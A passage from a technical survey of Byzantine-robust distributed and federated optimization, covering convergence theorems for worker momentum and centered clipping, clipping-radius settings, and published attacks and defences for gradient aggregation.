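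Momentum offers no protection in a round where most of the participating workers are Byzantine, which can happen when the server samples only a few workers. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* tests this case with the shift-back attack, in which each Byzantine worker sends the difference between the starting model and the current one whenever Byzantine workers have a majority. None of the aggregation rules tested with the momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues withstood the attack unless the method also used clipping.

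## The convergence rates and what they assume

Worker momentum reduces the spread of the honest workers' messages, and a robust aggregator's error shrinks with that spread. Karimireddy and colleagues use these two facts in Theorem VI to prove a guarantee for a whole training run. The guarantee holds for any L-smooth loss, convex or not, as long as all honest workers draw from the same data.

### Theorem VI

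Let Δ be the gap between the loss at the start and the lowest possible loss. For a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator and a run of T rounds, the theorem sets the step size to

η = the smaller of √[ (Δ + 5cδσ²/(16L)) / (20LTσ²(2/n + cδ)) ] and 1/(8L)

The first gradient enters each worker's momentum with full weight, and every later one enters with weight α = 8Lη. The result is

average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 16 √[ (σ²(1 + cδn)/(nT)) · (10LΔ + 3cδσ²) ] + 32LΔ/T + 20σ²(1 + cδn)/(nT)

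The average runs over all the models that the run visits, so the bound describes a model picked at random from the run, not the last one. Karimireddy and colleagues simplify it by dropping the constants and the terms that vanish faster:

average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≲ √[ (σ²/T)(1/n + δ) ]

The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so there is no error floor.

The 1/n term reflects the usual gain from adding workers. Without attackers, four times as many workers halve the bound. The δ term does not depend on n, so extra workers soon help very little if a fixed share is Byzantine. At δ = 0.2, going from 25 to 250 workers lowers the simplified bound by only 8%, compared with 68% when everyone is honest. More rounds keep lowering the bound, since running four times as long halves both parts.

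Karimireddy and colleagues advise smaller steps and heavier momentum as δ grows, which agrees with the formula for η as long as the LΔ part dominates. But their remark gives the order of both settings as √[(1/n + δ)/(Tσ²)], which grows with δ. The sum 1/n + δ should be in the denominator, as it is in the theorem.

### The proof in three steps

The proof tracks the ideal aggregate m̄, which is the average of the honest momenta, and the aggregate m̂ that the server actually gets.

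Lemma 9 bounds the distance between them by multiplying the earlier bound on the honest spread by cδ:

E‖m̂ₜ − m̄ₜ‖² ≤ 2cδσ²(α + (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹)

Lemma 10 uses smoothness to show that each step lowers the loss, up to two errors:

E f(xₜ) ≤ f(xₜ₋₁) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖² + ηE‖m̄ₜ − ∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖² + ηE‖m̂ₜ − m̄ₜ‖²

The last term is the attackers' contribution from Lemma 9. The one before it would exist without any attackers, because the average of the honest momenta is noisy and lags behind the model. Lemma 11 shows that this momentum error contracts. Writing eₜ for m̄ₜ − ∇f(xₜ₋₁),

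E‖eₜ‖² ≤ (1 − 2α/5)E‖eₜ₋₁‖² + (α/10)(E‖∇f(xₜ₋₂)‖² + E‖m̂ₜ₋₁ − m̄ₜ₋₁‖²) + 2α²σ²/n

Each round removes a fraction 2α/5 of the old error and adds new error from the model's latest move and from fresh noise. A longer step would add more error, but setting α = 8Lη keeps the added error smaller than the amount removed.

Karimireddy and colleagues then add the inequalities with weights that make the momentum errors cancel, and sum over all rounds. Apart from smaller terms, this leaves

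average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ (32LΔ + 10cδσ²)/(αT) + ασ²(20/n + 10cδ)

In this line, α must shrink as the planned run gets longer. At a fixed α = 0.1, the second part stays at σ²(2/n + cδ) however large T is, which is an error floor. If α is too small, the first part is large, because the steps are short and the noise of the first gradient lingers. The best compromise makes α proportional to 1/√T, so a run a hundred times longer needs an α ten times smaller. Both parts then fall as 1/√T.

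### Two billion rounds

Suppose one of 25 workers is an attacker, so δ = 0.04, and σ, L and Δ are all 1. With the constant c = 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for centered clipping, the bound is about 4,480/√T, which reaches 0.1 after about two billion rounds.

The squared gradient norm of an L-smooth loss is at most 2L times the gap to the minimum, so at the start it is at most 2. The convergence bound drops below 2 only after five million rounds. After 6,250 rounds, the length of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the bound is about 57.

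The bound is this large mostly because the analysis is loose in two places. The first is the factor 10LΔ + 3cδσ², which equals 490 here, with 480 of that due to noise in the first gradient. If the workers started with a very large batch, the bound would be closer to 640/√T, and the target would take about 41 million rounds. The second is the value of c. With c = 30, roughly what one clipping step achieves from a good, independent centre, the original bound becomes 66/√T and the target takes about 430,000 rounds. With no attackers, it takes about 10,000.

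The theorem therefore supports the scaling with T, n and δ, but it can't be used to predict how long a real run must be. Its momentum setting is more useful. When cδσ² is much larger than LΔ, as in this example, α is almost exactly 1/√T whatever the other constants are. For 6,250 rounds that means β ≈ 0.987, close to the 0.99 that Karimireddy and colleagues tested.

### The proof and the default code

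Lemma 9 applies the definition of a robust aggregator to momenta. The definition assumes that honest messages are independent of each other, and the proof for centered clipping also needs a centre that is independent of those messages. Raw gradients in the first round meet these conditions. In later rounds, each worker's gradient depends on the other workers' earlier noise, because that noise has moved the model at which the gradient is computed.

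Much of the argument still holds despite this. For the spread in Lemma 9 and the noise term in Lemma 11, it only requires fresh noise to average to zero given everything that came before, which remains true. Malinovsky and colleagues use the same kind of conditional independence in their proof for Muon, after writing each honest worker's momentum as a weighted average of past gradients.

The shared trajectory is also harmless for many rules if the noise has the same distribution at every model. Each honest momentum is then a common vector plus the worker's own averaged noise, which is independent of the other workers' noise. Adding a common vector to all messages shifts the output of a median or of Krum by that same vector.

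The centre is a more serious problem. At β = 0.99, 99% of the weight in an honest message is on the worker's previous message, and the server built the default centre from those previous messages. In Corollary V, Karimireddy and colleagues state that a single step is enough if the centre lies within ρ of the honest average. The proof also uses the independence condition, which they do not repeat in the corollary.

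The proof instead covers a procedure that splits the messages at random and iterates. Corollary V sets the number of iterations at 100 · log(3B²/(δρ²)), where B bounds the initial distance from the honest average. For B = 10ρ and δ = 0.04, that is about 890 iterations per round, compared with one in the default code.

For well-behaved noise, a short calculation covers the default code without any independence. Suppose the radius is large enough that the server clips no honest message. The honest offsets then enter in full, and one step from any centre v gives

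‖m̂ − m̄‖ ≤ δ(‖v − m̄‖ + τ)

The old error shrinks by a factor of δ every round, and the attackers add at most δτ. This argument fails if honest workers occasionally send very long messages, which bounded variance allows. It also requires the clipping radius τ to shrink along with the spread of the honest messages, because otherwise the attackers keep a constant influence while α goes to zero.

Assuming independence can shorten a proof, but it can also change the result. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) criticises the analysis of DP-BREM, a private training method, for treating the workers' momenta as independent and identically distributed. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and says it led to a convergence rate that contradicts a known lower bound.

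### A faster variant

Momentum-based variance reduction corrects for the lag of ordinary momentum. Each worker computes the gradient of its new mini-batch twice, at the current model and at the previous one, and updates its average d by

d ← g(x_new) + (1 − α)(d − g(x_old))

The difference between the two gradients carries the old average over to the current model. On average the lag disappears, so α can be smaller for the same step size. In Theorem VII, Karimireddy and colleagues combine this update with a robust aggregator and obtain

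average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≲ (Lσ√(cδ + 1/n)/T)^(2/3)

To reach a target ten times smaller, this variant needs about 32 times as many rounds, while ordinary worker momentum needs 100 times as many. With the full constants from the appendix, the example with 25 workers and one attacker gives about 3,540/T^(2/3), so reaching the target of 0.1 takes 6.7 million rounds instead of two billion.

The faster rate requires a stronger smoothness assumption. Theorem VI asks only that the true gradient change slowly, while Theorem VII asks the same of the individual mini-batch gradients, in the mean square:

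E‖gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)‖² ≤ L²‖x − y‖²

The mini-batch condition can require a much larger L than the true gradient does. In a one-parameter problem where half the examples have curvature 101 and the other half −99, the average loss has curvature 1, so L = 1 is enough for the true gradient, but the mini-batch condition with one example per batch needs L = 100.

The proof also gives every worker a batch of size T in the first round, which roughly doubles the total number of gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues do this to simplify the calculation and say that changing step sizes would avoid it. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) presents Byz-DM21, a method for workers that compress their messages, which uses no large batches. It applies momentum twice to reduce both gradient noise and compression error, and a second version adds variance reduction.

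### In what sense the rates are optimal

Karimireddy and colleagues call their rates optimal. Without attackers, this means the rates match the limits on how fast any stochastic gradient method can converge on smooth non-convex losses, which Arjevani and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019). Theorem VI matches the limit of 1/√T, and Theorem VII matches the limit of T^(−2/3) that applies under the stronger smoothness assumption.

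When there are attackers, the claim rests on an analogy with the one-round limit of order δρ². Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the δ in the training rate to the same effect, but do not prove a lower bound for a whole training run with memory.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, supply such a bound for a broad class of methods that includes worker momentum. To bring the expected gradient length below √ε, these methods need in the worst case at least on the order of

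LΔσ²(cδ + 1/((1 − δ)n))/ε² + LΔ/ε

rounds. Solving Theorem VI for T gives the same dependence on δ, n and ε, provided that LΔ is not small compared with cδσ². Shi and colleagues also construct methods that reach their bound up to logarithmic factors. The faster rate of Theorem VII does not contradict it, since the bound assumes only that the workers' true gradients are smooth.

The "worst case" here includes an aggregation rule that always makes the largest error the definition permits, in the most harmful direction, so a particular rule may do better than the bound. Shi and colleagues compare this with a result by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), who considered the best possible rule for convex losses and assumed bounded gradients. In that setting, the attackers' term is proportional to δ² instead of δ, which makes it 25 times smaller at δ = 0.04.

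A variation on the proof of Theorem II shows that the noise assumption explains at least part of the difference. Suppose that an honest gradient contains an extra −σ/√p with probability p = δ/(2T). On average, at most δn/2 workers send such a value during the run. If the honest workers had no noise, δn Byzantine workers could usually fake exactly the same records, so even a complete history of every worker would not distinguish the two cases. The true gradients in the two cases differ by σ√p, so the squared difference is δσ²/(2T). This is proportional to δ rather than δ², but unlike the floor in Theorem II, it vanishes as T grows.

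### Guarantees without independence

Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid the independence problem by using a definition without probabilities. They call a rule (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest group, the distance between the output and the group's average is at most λ times the group's diameter, which is the largest distance between two members. The condition covers every possible set of vectors, so it applies however the momenta depend on each other.

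With β = √(1 − 24ηL) and a step size proportional to 1/√T, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient is of order

√[ (σ²/T)(1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) ]

This holds for any f below n/2. Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for centered clipping stops at about a tenth.

The smallest possible λ is f/(n − f). Minimum diameter averaging comes within a factor of two of it by averaging the n − f messages that lie closest together. Finding them can be slow. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, there are about 4.5 million groups to compare. The table gives the guarantees for the example with σ = L = Δ = 1 and a model with many parameters.

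| Rule and analysis | Attackers among 25 | Bound | Rounds to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Theorem VI | 0 | 10/√T | 10,000 |
| Minimum diameter averaging (Farhadkhani and colleagues) | 1 | 205/√T | 4.2 million |
| Centered clipping, Theorem VII | 1 | 3,540/T^(2/3) | 6.7 million |
| Trimmed mean (Farhadkhani and colleagues) | 1 | 1,000/√T | 100 million |
| Centered clipping, Theorem VI | 1 | 4,480/√T | 2.0 billion |
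| Geometric median (Farhadkhani and colleagues) | 1 | 4,890/√T | 2.4 billion |

The new definition leads to a looser bound for large groups. A diameter depends on the two most distant honest messages, and the proof allows for a larger diameter as the number of workers grows. At δ = 0.2, increasing the number of workers from 25 to 250 roughly triples the bound for minimum diameter averaging, whereas Theorem VI's bound falls slightly.

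Farhadkhani and colleagues leave centered clipping out of their theorem because its radius depends on σ and it needs a starting guess with a known error, which they consider impractical. They still included it in their experiments, a set of 7,560 runs on three image datasets. With 5 Byzantine workers and β = 0.99, the rules that satisfy their definition consistently performed nearly as well as training without attackers. Centered clipping at β = 0.99 withstood *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10 but lost much of its accuracy under label-flipping. It could do well at β = 0.9, so its lead in the 2021 experiments depends on the settings.

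(f, κ)-robustness removes the penalty for large groups, because it measures the honest messages by their average squared distance from the mean instead of their diameter. For this definition, Ruan and colleagues prove that worker momentum with β = 1 − 32ηL gives, for workers with the same data,

average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ order of (Δ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T

Without momentum, the rate in T is the same but a floor of order κσ² remains. The proof that this floor is real uses a rule that makes the largest permitted error in the same direction every round. The floor is higher than the δσ² floor in Theorem II for rules such as Krum, whose κ is much larger than δ.

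Ruan and colleagues also show a faster rate for losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*). Every strongly convex function and some non-convex ones meet this condition. With decreasing step sizes, the excess loss then falls as 1/T.

In one of their tests, 17 honest workers with similar data trained on MNIST with one image per mini-batch. Robust rules applied to raw gradients did much worse than plain averaging with momentum. Adding worker momentum to the robust rules brought their results close to those of plain averaging, as the theory predicts when noise causes the error.

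Whether this theory covers centered clipping depends on the rule's κ. Shi and colleagues derive a κ of 18√2 · δ · √(number of honest workers), which grows with the size of the group. For one attacker among 25 workers it is 5.0, compared with 0.27 for the trimmed mean. Wang and colleagues' bound gives 0.26, but only for the ideal clipping radius, which the server cannot compute. So several older rules have a sound convergence proof without the independence assumption, but the default version of centered clipping still lacks one.

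### Other assumptions about noise and smoothness

Theorem VI bounds an average over many hypothetical runs, so a single run can be much worse. Islamov and colleagues prove a bound that holds for a single run with any chosen probability, and this bound grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. Without privacy noise, their algorithm is worker momentum with an (f, κ)-robust rule. If the workers have the same data, the average squared gradient again falls to zero as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

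In return, they assume sub-Gaussian noise, whose large values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. That excludes the skewed distribution on which the median fails. The "weaker assumptions" in their title are weaker than those of earlier work on private training, which often required bounded gradients. Their noise assumption is stronger than the one in Theorem VI.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* relaxes the other main assumption by letting the gradient change faster where it is large, so a single constant L no longer has to cover the steepest parts of the loss. For momentum with fixed-length steps, the paper proves that the gradient norm shrinks at a rate of K^(−1/4) over K rounds, down to a floor that depends on the aggregation rule and on how much the workers' data differ. This corresponds to a rate of 1/√K for the squared norm.

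Differential privacy changes the result more fundamentally. When each worker adds privacy noise to its own messages, Islamov and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to R + R^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, with

R = √d/(√G · ε) + √(cδ) · √d/ε + √(cδ)

Here d is the number of parameters, G is the number of honest workers, and ε is now the privacy budget, where a smaller value means stronger protection. T does not appear because a longer run needs more noise in every round to stay within the same budget. In the middle term, the penalties for privacy and robustness multiply, and adding honest workers does not reduce this term if δ stays the same.

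For a million parameters, 20 honest workers and ε = 8, the first term alone is 28, so the bound is not useful for a model of that size. On MNIST, with 20 honest workers and budgets between 3 and 23, their algorithm nevertheless matched or beat the two other methods in the comparison.

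## Setting the clipping radius and centre, and attacks that target them

Centered clipping has two settings, the radius τ and the centre v. The proof of Theorem IV needs a radius of order ρ/√δ, so the right value depends on the spread ρ among honest workers and the share δ of attackers, neither of which is available to the server.

### One radius for every experiment

Karimireddy and colleagues used τ = 100 in all their experiments unless they stated otherwise. They argue that a defence has to work without retuning, because an attacker can switch attacks after the operator has tuned the defence.

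No single value of the clipping radius τ can suit every problem, because τ is a length in the same units as the gradients. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves the task unchanged but makes every gradient ten times longer, so the same radius becomes ten times smaller relative to the gradients.

The default radius accounts for momentum. It is 100 · (1 − β) if workers send averaged momentum, and stays at 100 if they use the usual form, which omits the factor α. The paper justifies this by saying that the radius should be proportional to the variance of the messages, but its proof makes the radius proportional to ρ, which behaves like a standard deviation. With averaged momentum, raising β from 0 to 0.99 cuts the standard deviation of honest messages to 7% of its original value but cuts the default radius to 1%, so the radius becomes seven times smaller relative to the spread of honest messages.

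Karimireddy and colleagues tried τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and the final accuracy was stable at all three values. They switched momentum off to exclude its effect, so the test does not cover clipping with momentum, the combination they recommend. Also, if the gradients were much shorter than 1,000, the largest radius clipped nothing and the server computed a plain average. Good accuracy at that setting would then mean only that plain averaging works under the attacks tested.

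The radius clearly mattered in another of their experiments, where 4 of 10 workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Centered clipping with a radius of τ = 100 easily withstood this attack, even without momentum.

### Radii that failed

Özfatura and colleagues came to less reassuring results. They used averaged momentum with τ = 0.1 and τ = 1, and left out larger values because training became more prone to diverge at τ = 10 and above. Dividing their radii by 1 − β puts them on the same scale as the default of 100:

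| β | Default radius for averaged momentum | τ = 0.1 on the original scale | τ = 1 on the original scale | τ = 10 on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At β = 0.99, the default radius is τ = 1, and the radii that caused problems are at least ten times larger. At β = 0.9, however, the default is τ = 10. The paper does not specify which values of β or which attacks led to divergence, so it is unclear whether the default radius was among the settings that failed.

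Small radii also hurt training when the workers' data differed. Without attackers, τ = 0.1 with β = 0.99 was less accurate than the other rules on MNIST, and τ = 0.1 with worker momentum failed to converge on CIFAR-10. With one label-flipping worker among 25 and β = 0.99, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.9% at τ = 0.1 and 84.8% at τ = 1. With five such workers on MNIST, accuracy at τ = 0.1 averaged 52.7% over five runs with a standard deviation of 43 points, so some runs must have trained almost normally while others learned almost nothing.

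Suppose the honest messages lie at a typical distance D from the centre, mostly in different directions, and the clipping radius τ is smaller than D. The server then shortens each honest offset by the factor τ/D. The differences between workers largely cancel in the average, and the centre moves only the fraction τ/D of the way to the honest mean. This has the same effect as adding a layer of momentum at the server, with weight τ/D on the newest value. For D = 5 and τ = 0.1, the weight is 2%, which adds an average delay of 49 rounds to the 99 rounds from worker momentum at β = 0.99.

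Averaging twice in a row can make training unstable. In the one-parameter bowl with η = 0.1, weights of 1% and 2% on the newest values make the model swing more and more widely around the minimum once the curvature μ exceeds about 0.3. Training with worker momentum alone stays stable at those curvatures. Özfatura and colleagues suspect a similar cause, the combination of a very small radius with the small weight 1 − β on new gradients. When all workers have the same data, D shrinks as β rises, which makes the problem milder. Differences between workers' data do not average out over time, so they keep D large.

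The absence of the extra layer of momentum may also explain why τ = 0.1 worked in the 2021 test. Workers in that test sent raw gradients, so clipping was the only source of delay.

### How much influence a radius allows

The same calculation gives the lasting effect of an attack. Suppose that all δn Byzantine workers push in one direction and each uses its full allowance τ. The centre comes to rest where the honest messages pull back equally hard, at a distance from the honest mean of roughly

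(δ/(1 − δ)) · max(τ, D)

For δ = 0.2, the bias is a quarter of τ or D, whichever is larger. If τ is above D, doubling it doubles the bias. Reducing τ when it is already below D shortens both honest and false offsets, so the bias stays the same but the aggregate reacts more slowly.

A radius near D is sensible when the noise has no extreme values. The theoretical radius ρ/√δ is about 3.2 times D at δ = 0.2, because the proof must also hold when honest workers occasionally send very long messages.

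A fixed clipping radius τ can leave an error even when the honest workers all agree and the centre starts at their shared value. Suppose that 20 honest workers send 0, the centre starts at 0, and 5 Byzantine workers send τ/2. Every message is within τ of the centre, so nothing is clipped and the server moves the centre to the plain average, 0.1τ. The honest messages are now 0.1τ below the centre and the Byzantine ones 0.4τ above it. All of them are still within the radius and their offsets sum to zero, so further iterations don't move the centre.

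The median and Krum would return exactly 0 here. Centered clipping with a fixed radius has no finite κ because of its remaining error. For rules without a finite κ, Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the aggregation step at a few checkpoints of a simulated run to estimate how well the output agrees with the true gradient. This estimate measures robustness to the simulated attack but doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

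The example is consistent with Theorem IV, because the theorem's radius shrinks with the honest spread. If the honest messages are identical and the centre is exact, the prescribed radius is zero and the false messages have no effect. If the centre is off by a distance B, the prescribed radius for δ = 0.1 is 5.3B. One iteration then leaves at most 63% of the error, and repeating it with a proportionally smaller radius each time brings the error down to zero. The server needs ρ and an upper limit on B to follow this schedule.

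### Adapting the radius to the messages

Since most messages are honest, the server can estimate a suitable radius from them. For example, it can set τ in each iteration to the median distance between the messages and the centre. A minority of Byzantine workers cannot push this median above the largest honest distance. In the example with identical honest messages, the radius is zero if the centre equals the honest message. Otherwise, each iteration reduces the error to at most 2δ times its previous value, or 40% at δ = 0.2.

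Setting the radius to the median distance makes the server clip about half of all messages, which brings back some of the bias that medians have on skewed noise. Multiplying that radius by 1/√δ, as the theory suggests, would leave more honest messages unclipped. In the same example, the error still shrinks to zero for any δ up to about 0.38.

The Huber variant of Gaucher and colleagues also adapts its threshold to the messages, and it has a proof. The alternative rule of Wang and colleagues still needs a suitable radius.

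With an adaptive radius, the server must know all the distances before it can clip anything, so it cannot process gradients one by one as they arrive. The method of Otsuka and colleagues must process them this way, so it uses a radius fixed in advance. Their theory assumes that no honest gradient is longer than a known bound G. The server keeps the centre within G of zero and sets τ = 2G, so it never clips an honest message.

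That radius does not shrink during training, so the limit on the attackers' influence never tightens. Otsuka and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. It did well against most attacks but reached only about 60% accuracy under inner-product manipulation, compared with 94% and 96% for two methods that use momentum. The researchers expect that adding momentum and tuning the clipping radius would narrow the gap.

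### An attack aimed at the centre

By default, the centre is the previous aggregate. Any worker can calculate it from the models the server sends out before and after each step, because they differ by the aggregate multiplied by the step size η, which is easy to guess.

Older attacks place their false messages around the current honest mean. The offset of such a message from the clipping centre is the sum of the vector from the centre to the honest mean and the attacker's perturbation. If this offset is longer than the clipping radius τ, the server shortens both parts by the same factor. Part of the clipped message then moves the aggregate towards the honest mean, which helps training.

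Özfatura and colleagues argue that much of centered clipping's apparent strength comes from attackers targeting a different point from the one the defence uses. Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, places the false messages around the last aggregate, which is the point the defence uses, so the perturbation can use the whole clipping radius.

Clipping limits the length of an offset but not its direction, and the attack also exploits this. Its perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the recent aggregates. Worker momentum makes the aggregates change slowly, so the perturbations also keep nearly the same direction and their effect accumulates, as in other time-coupled attacks. The distorted aggregate then becomes the centre for the next round.

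Comparing each message's angle to the last aggregate would not expose the false messages, because on average they align with it more closely than the honest ones do. With β = 0.99 and τ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity to the last aggregate was 0.27 for the false messages and 0.04 for the honest ones. At τ = 0.1, the values were 0.75 and 0.3. A filter that removed the least aligned messages would therefore discard honest ones first.

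### Results against centered clipping

Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and averaged five runs with different seeds. For CIFAR-10 they kept the network, batch size and learning-rate schedule of the 2021 experiments. When all workers had similar data and β was 0.99, the attack lowered the accuracy of centered clipping by nearly 35 percentage points on CIFAR-10, by 40 on CIFAR-100 and by 5 to 7 on Fashion-MNIST. The two older time-coupled attacks did far less damage at the same settings:

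| Dataset | τ | Attack on the centre | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner-product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 48.9% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 64.8% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 19.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 33.4% | 49.4% | 44.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 83.8% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 85.2% | 89.2% | 88.3% |

The smaller radius helped against the new attack but lowered accuracy under both older ones. It also reduced the damage by far less than tenfold, as expected if τ = 0.1 is below the typical distance D of the honest messages.

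Momentum still improved accuracy under the attack. On CIFAR-10 with τ = 1, accuracy rose from 22.8% at β = 0 to 46.2% at β = 0.9 and 48.9% at β = 0.99. It fell sharply as the number of attackers grew. At β = 0.99 and τ = 1, it was 85.1% with one attacker among 25 workers, 79.6% with two and 65.9% with three. Without momentum, a single attacker lowered the accuracy of centered clipping to 60.4%, while the geometric median and the trimmed mean stayed above 81%.

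The attack also harmed other rules when there were more attackers. With five attackers at β = 0.99, the trimmed mean reached 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and the geometric median 52.6%. Neither rule uses the last aggregate as a centre, so the attack must also work in a way that doesn't depend on that centre.

On CIFAR-10 at β = 0.99, centered clipping reached 59.3% accuracy when the attackers placed the perpendicular perturbation around the current honest mean, and 49.3% when they placed it around the last aggregate, which is the clipping centre. Accuracy was about 85% under the weaker attacks, so most of the loss came from the steady perpendicular push and only about ten points from aiming at the centre. Aiming at the centre lowered accuracy more at β = 0.9, from 63.6% to 46.2%.

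Perturbations ten or a hundred times longer were about equally effective against centered clipping, because a very distant message contributes the same as one exactly τ from the centre in the same direction. An attacker can therefore make the maximum contribution without knowing the centre. Knowing it lets the attacker make its false messages less conspicuous, which matters if the server also uses other checks.

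In most of the tests, the attacker sees all the honest messages, but the attack can also work without this access. A version that used only what the server broadcasts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40.1% at β = 0.9 and 57.0% at β = 0.99.

Özfatura and colleagues interpret the training loss under attack as a sign that the model converges to a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The loss curve is not enough to show this, because training can also level off where the slope is nonzero. In the one-parameter bowl, a steady push makes training level off at the point where the slope exactly balances the bias.

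### Theorems and default settings

The attack is consistent with the convergence theorems. Theorem IV holds whatever Byzantine workers send, and its proof assumes that every false message ends up as far as τ from the centre in the most harmful direction. Five attackers among 25 workers are also twice the share that the proof covers. With one or two attackers, the guarantee is too loose for these accuracies to violate it.

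The practical advice from 2021 is harder to defend, because the new attack succeeded against the default combination of β = 0.99 and τ = 1. Centered clipping with momentum had done well against the older time-coupled attacks, but those attacks used small perturbations, probably well below what the radius allows, so the tests did not measure how much harm the default radius permits.

In the bowl with μ = 0.1, σ = 1, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.2, a radius of 1 lets the attackers shift the resting point by 2.5. *A Little Is Enough* shifted it just as far when the server took the median of raw gradients, so the benefit of momentum is gone. The theoretical radius ρ/√δ is 0.22 in this case and limits the shift to 0.56. The ratio between the two shifts depends on the scale of the gradients and will differ for a neural network. Özfatura and colleagues tested only fixed radii, so their results don't show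 how well centered clipping would do with a radius that follows the spread among honest workers.

### Sequential clipping with a moving centre

As a defence, Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centered clipping, which makes the centre harder to predict. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It sorts the workers by the cosine similarity between their messages and the last aggregate, and cuts the sorted list into clusters.
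2. It forms small groups by randomly drawing one worker from each cluster.
3. It averages the messages of the first group and clips this average around the last aggregate.
4. It uses the result as the centre for the second group, and continues until it has processed every group.

Colluding workers tend to send similar messages, so they should fall into the same cluster and therefore be placed in different groups. In the experiments, each group had about three members, so a false message was averaged with about two honest ones. Ordinary iterative centered clipping also moves its centre, but uses all the messages in every iteration.

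The sorting can fail if the false messages have varying angles to the last aggregate, because they then fall into several clusters and two attackers can end up in one group. Özfatura and colleagues see this risk mainly with *A Little Is Enough*. They recommend β = 0.9, which reduces noise among the honest workers and so makes the clusters more reliable.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, sequential clipping improved accuracy under every attack, whether the workers' data was similar or different. At β = 0.9, its accuracy was close to that of training without attackers. A variant that clips twice fully withstood the attack on the centre at every β, but did about as well as ordinary centered clipping against the other attacks. The paper shows these results only as training curves, so the size of the gains is hard to compare with the earlier losses.

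Dilution within the groups is probably a more important reason for the improvement than hiding the centre. The perturbation had length 1 in the main experiments, and averaging it with two honest messages reduces it to a third. Hiding the centre doesn't prevent an attacker from sending a distant message in a fixed direction, which has the full effect that clipping allows wherever the centre is.

An attacker who knows the defence could offset the dilution by sending longer messages, because the server clips only the group averages. In the algorithm as printed, a group whose average lies within τ of the current centre replaces that centre completely, so the last groups largely determine the result. If the last group contains an attacker, a single long message can move the final aggregate by the full τ, whereas under ordinary centered clipping five attackers among 25 workers can move it by only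 0.2τ in a round. The published tests do not include an attack adapted to sequential clipping in this way.

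## Other defences that keep a record of each worker

Centered clipping does not try to identify the attackers, so they keep some influence for the whole run. A server can instead collect evidence on each worker and exclude those it suspects. This approach suits small steady pushes, because they add up faster than the noise from honest workers.

### Byzantine SGD

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, developed the idea for convex losses, which never curve downward. They assume that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance V of the true one, and the server keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point x₁. For each worker i, the server maintains two running sums over the rounds t:

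Bᵢ = Σ gᵢ(xₜ) and Aᵢ = Σ ⟨gᵢ(xₜ), xₜ − x₁⟩

Let B and A be the same sums for the true gradient, which the server does not know. On a convex loss, a worker's false gradients slow progress towards the minimum x* only through the sum of ⟨gᵢ(xₜ) − ∇f(xₜ), xₜ − x*⟩, apart from the effect of very large single messages. This sum equals

(Aᵢ − A) + ⟨Bᵢ − B, x₁ − x*⟩

The minimum is at most D away from x₁, so a worker whose two sums stay close to the true ones cannot have done much harm.

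An honest worker's errors average to zero and none is longer than V. Their sum is therefore a random walk with limited steps, and a concentration bound limits how far it can stray. With probability at least 1 − p, every honest worker satisfies, in every round t,

‖Bᵢ − B‖ ≤ 2V√(t · log(16nT/p))

The server uses one worker's sum in place of B, choosing a sum that is close to more than half of all the sums. It permanently removes any worker whose sum is more than 4V√(T · log(16nT/p)) from this one, and applies a similar limit to Aᵢ. In a third check, before updating the model, it compares the current round's gradients and removes any worker whose gradient is more than 4V from the middle.

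These limits are generous. For 25 workers, 6,250 rounds, V = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit on the distance between sums is about 1,390. An attacker who adds 0.25 in the same direction every round reaches it after roughly 5,600 rounds, near the end of the run. The guarantee still holds if some attackers are never caught, because an attacker who stays within the limit can push by at most 0.22 per round on average, or 0.025 in a run a hundred times longer.

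Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the method brings the loss within ε of its minimum after

1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + δ²/ε²

rounds, for any δ below one half. Alistarh and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the last two terms. Adding workers speeds up training almost as much as it would without attackers until n reaches about 1/δ², which is 25 workers at δ = 0.2 and 625 at δ = 0.04. If each worker instead averaged enough gradients within every round to make its message accurate, it would need on the order of 1/ε³ gradients in total.

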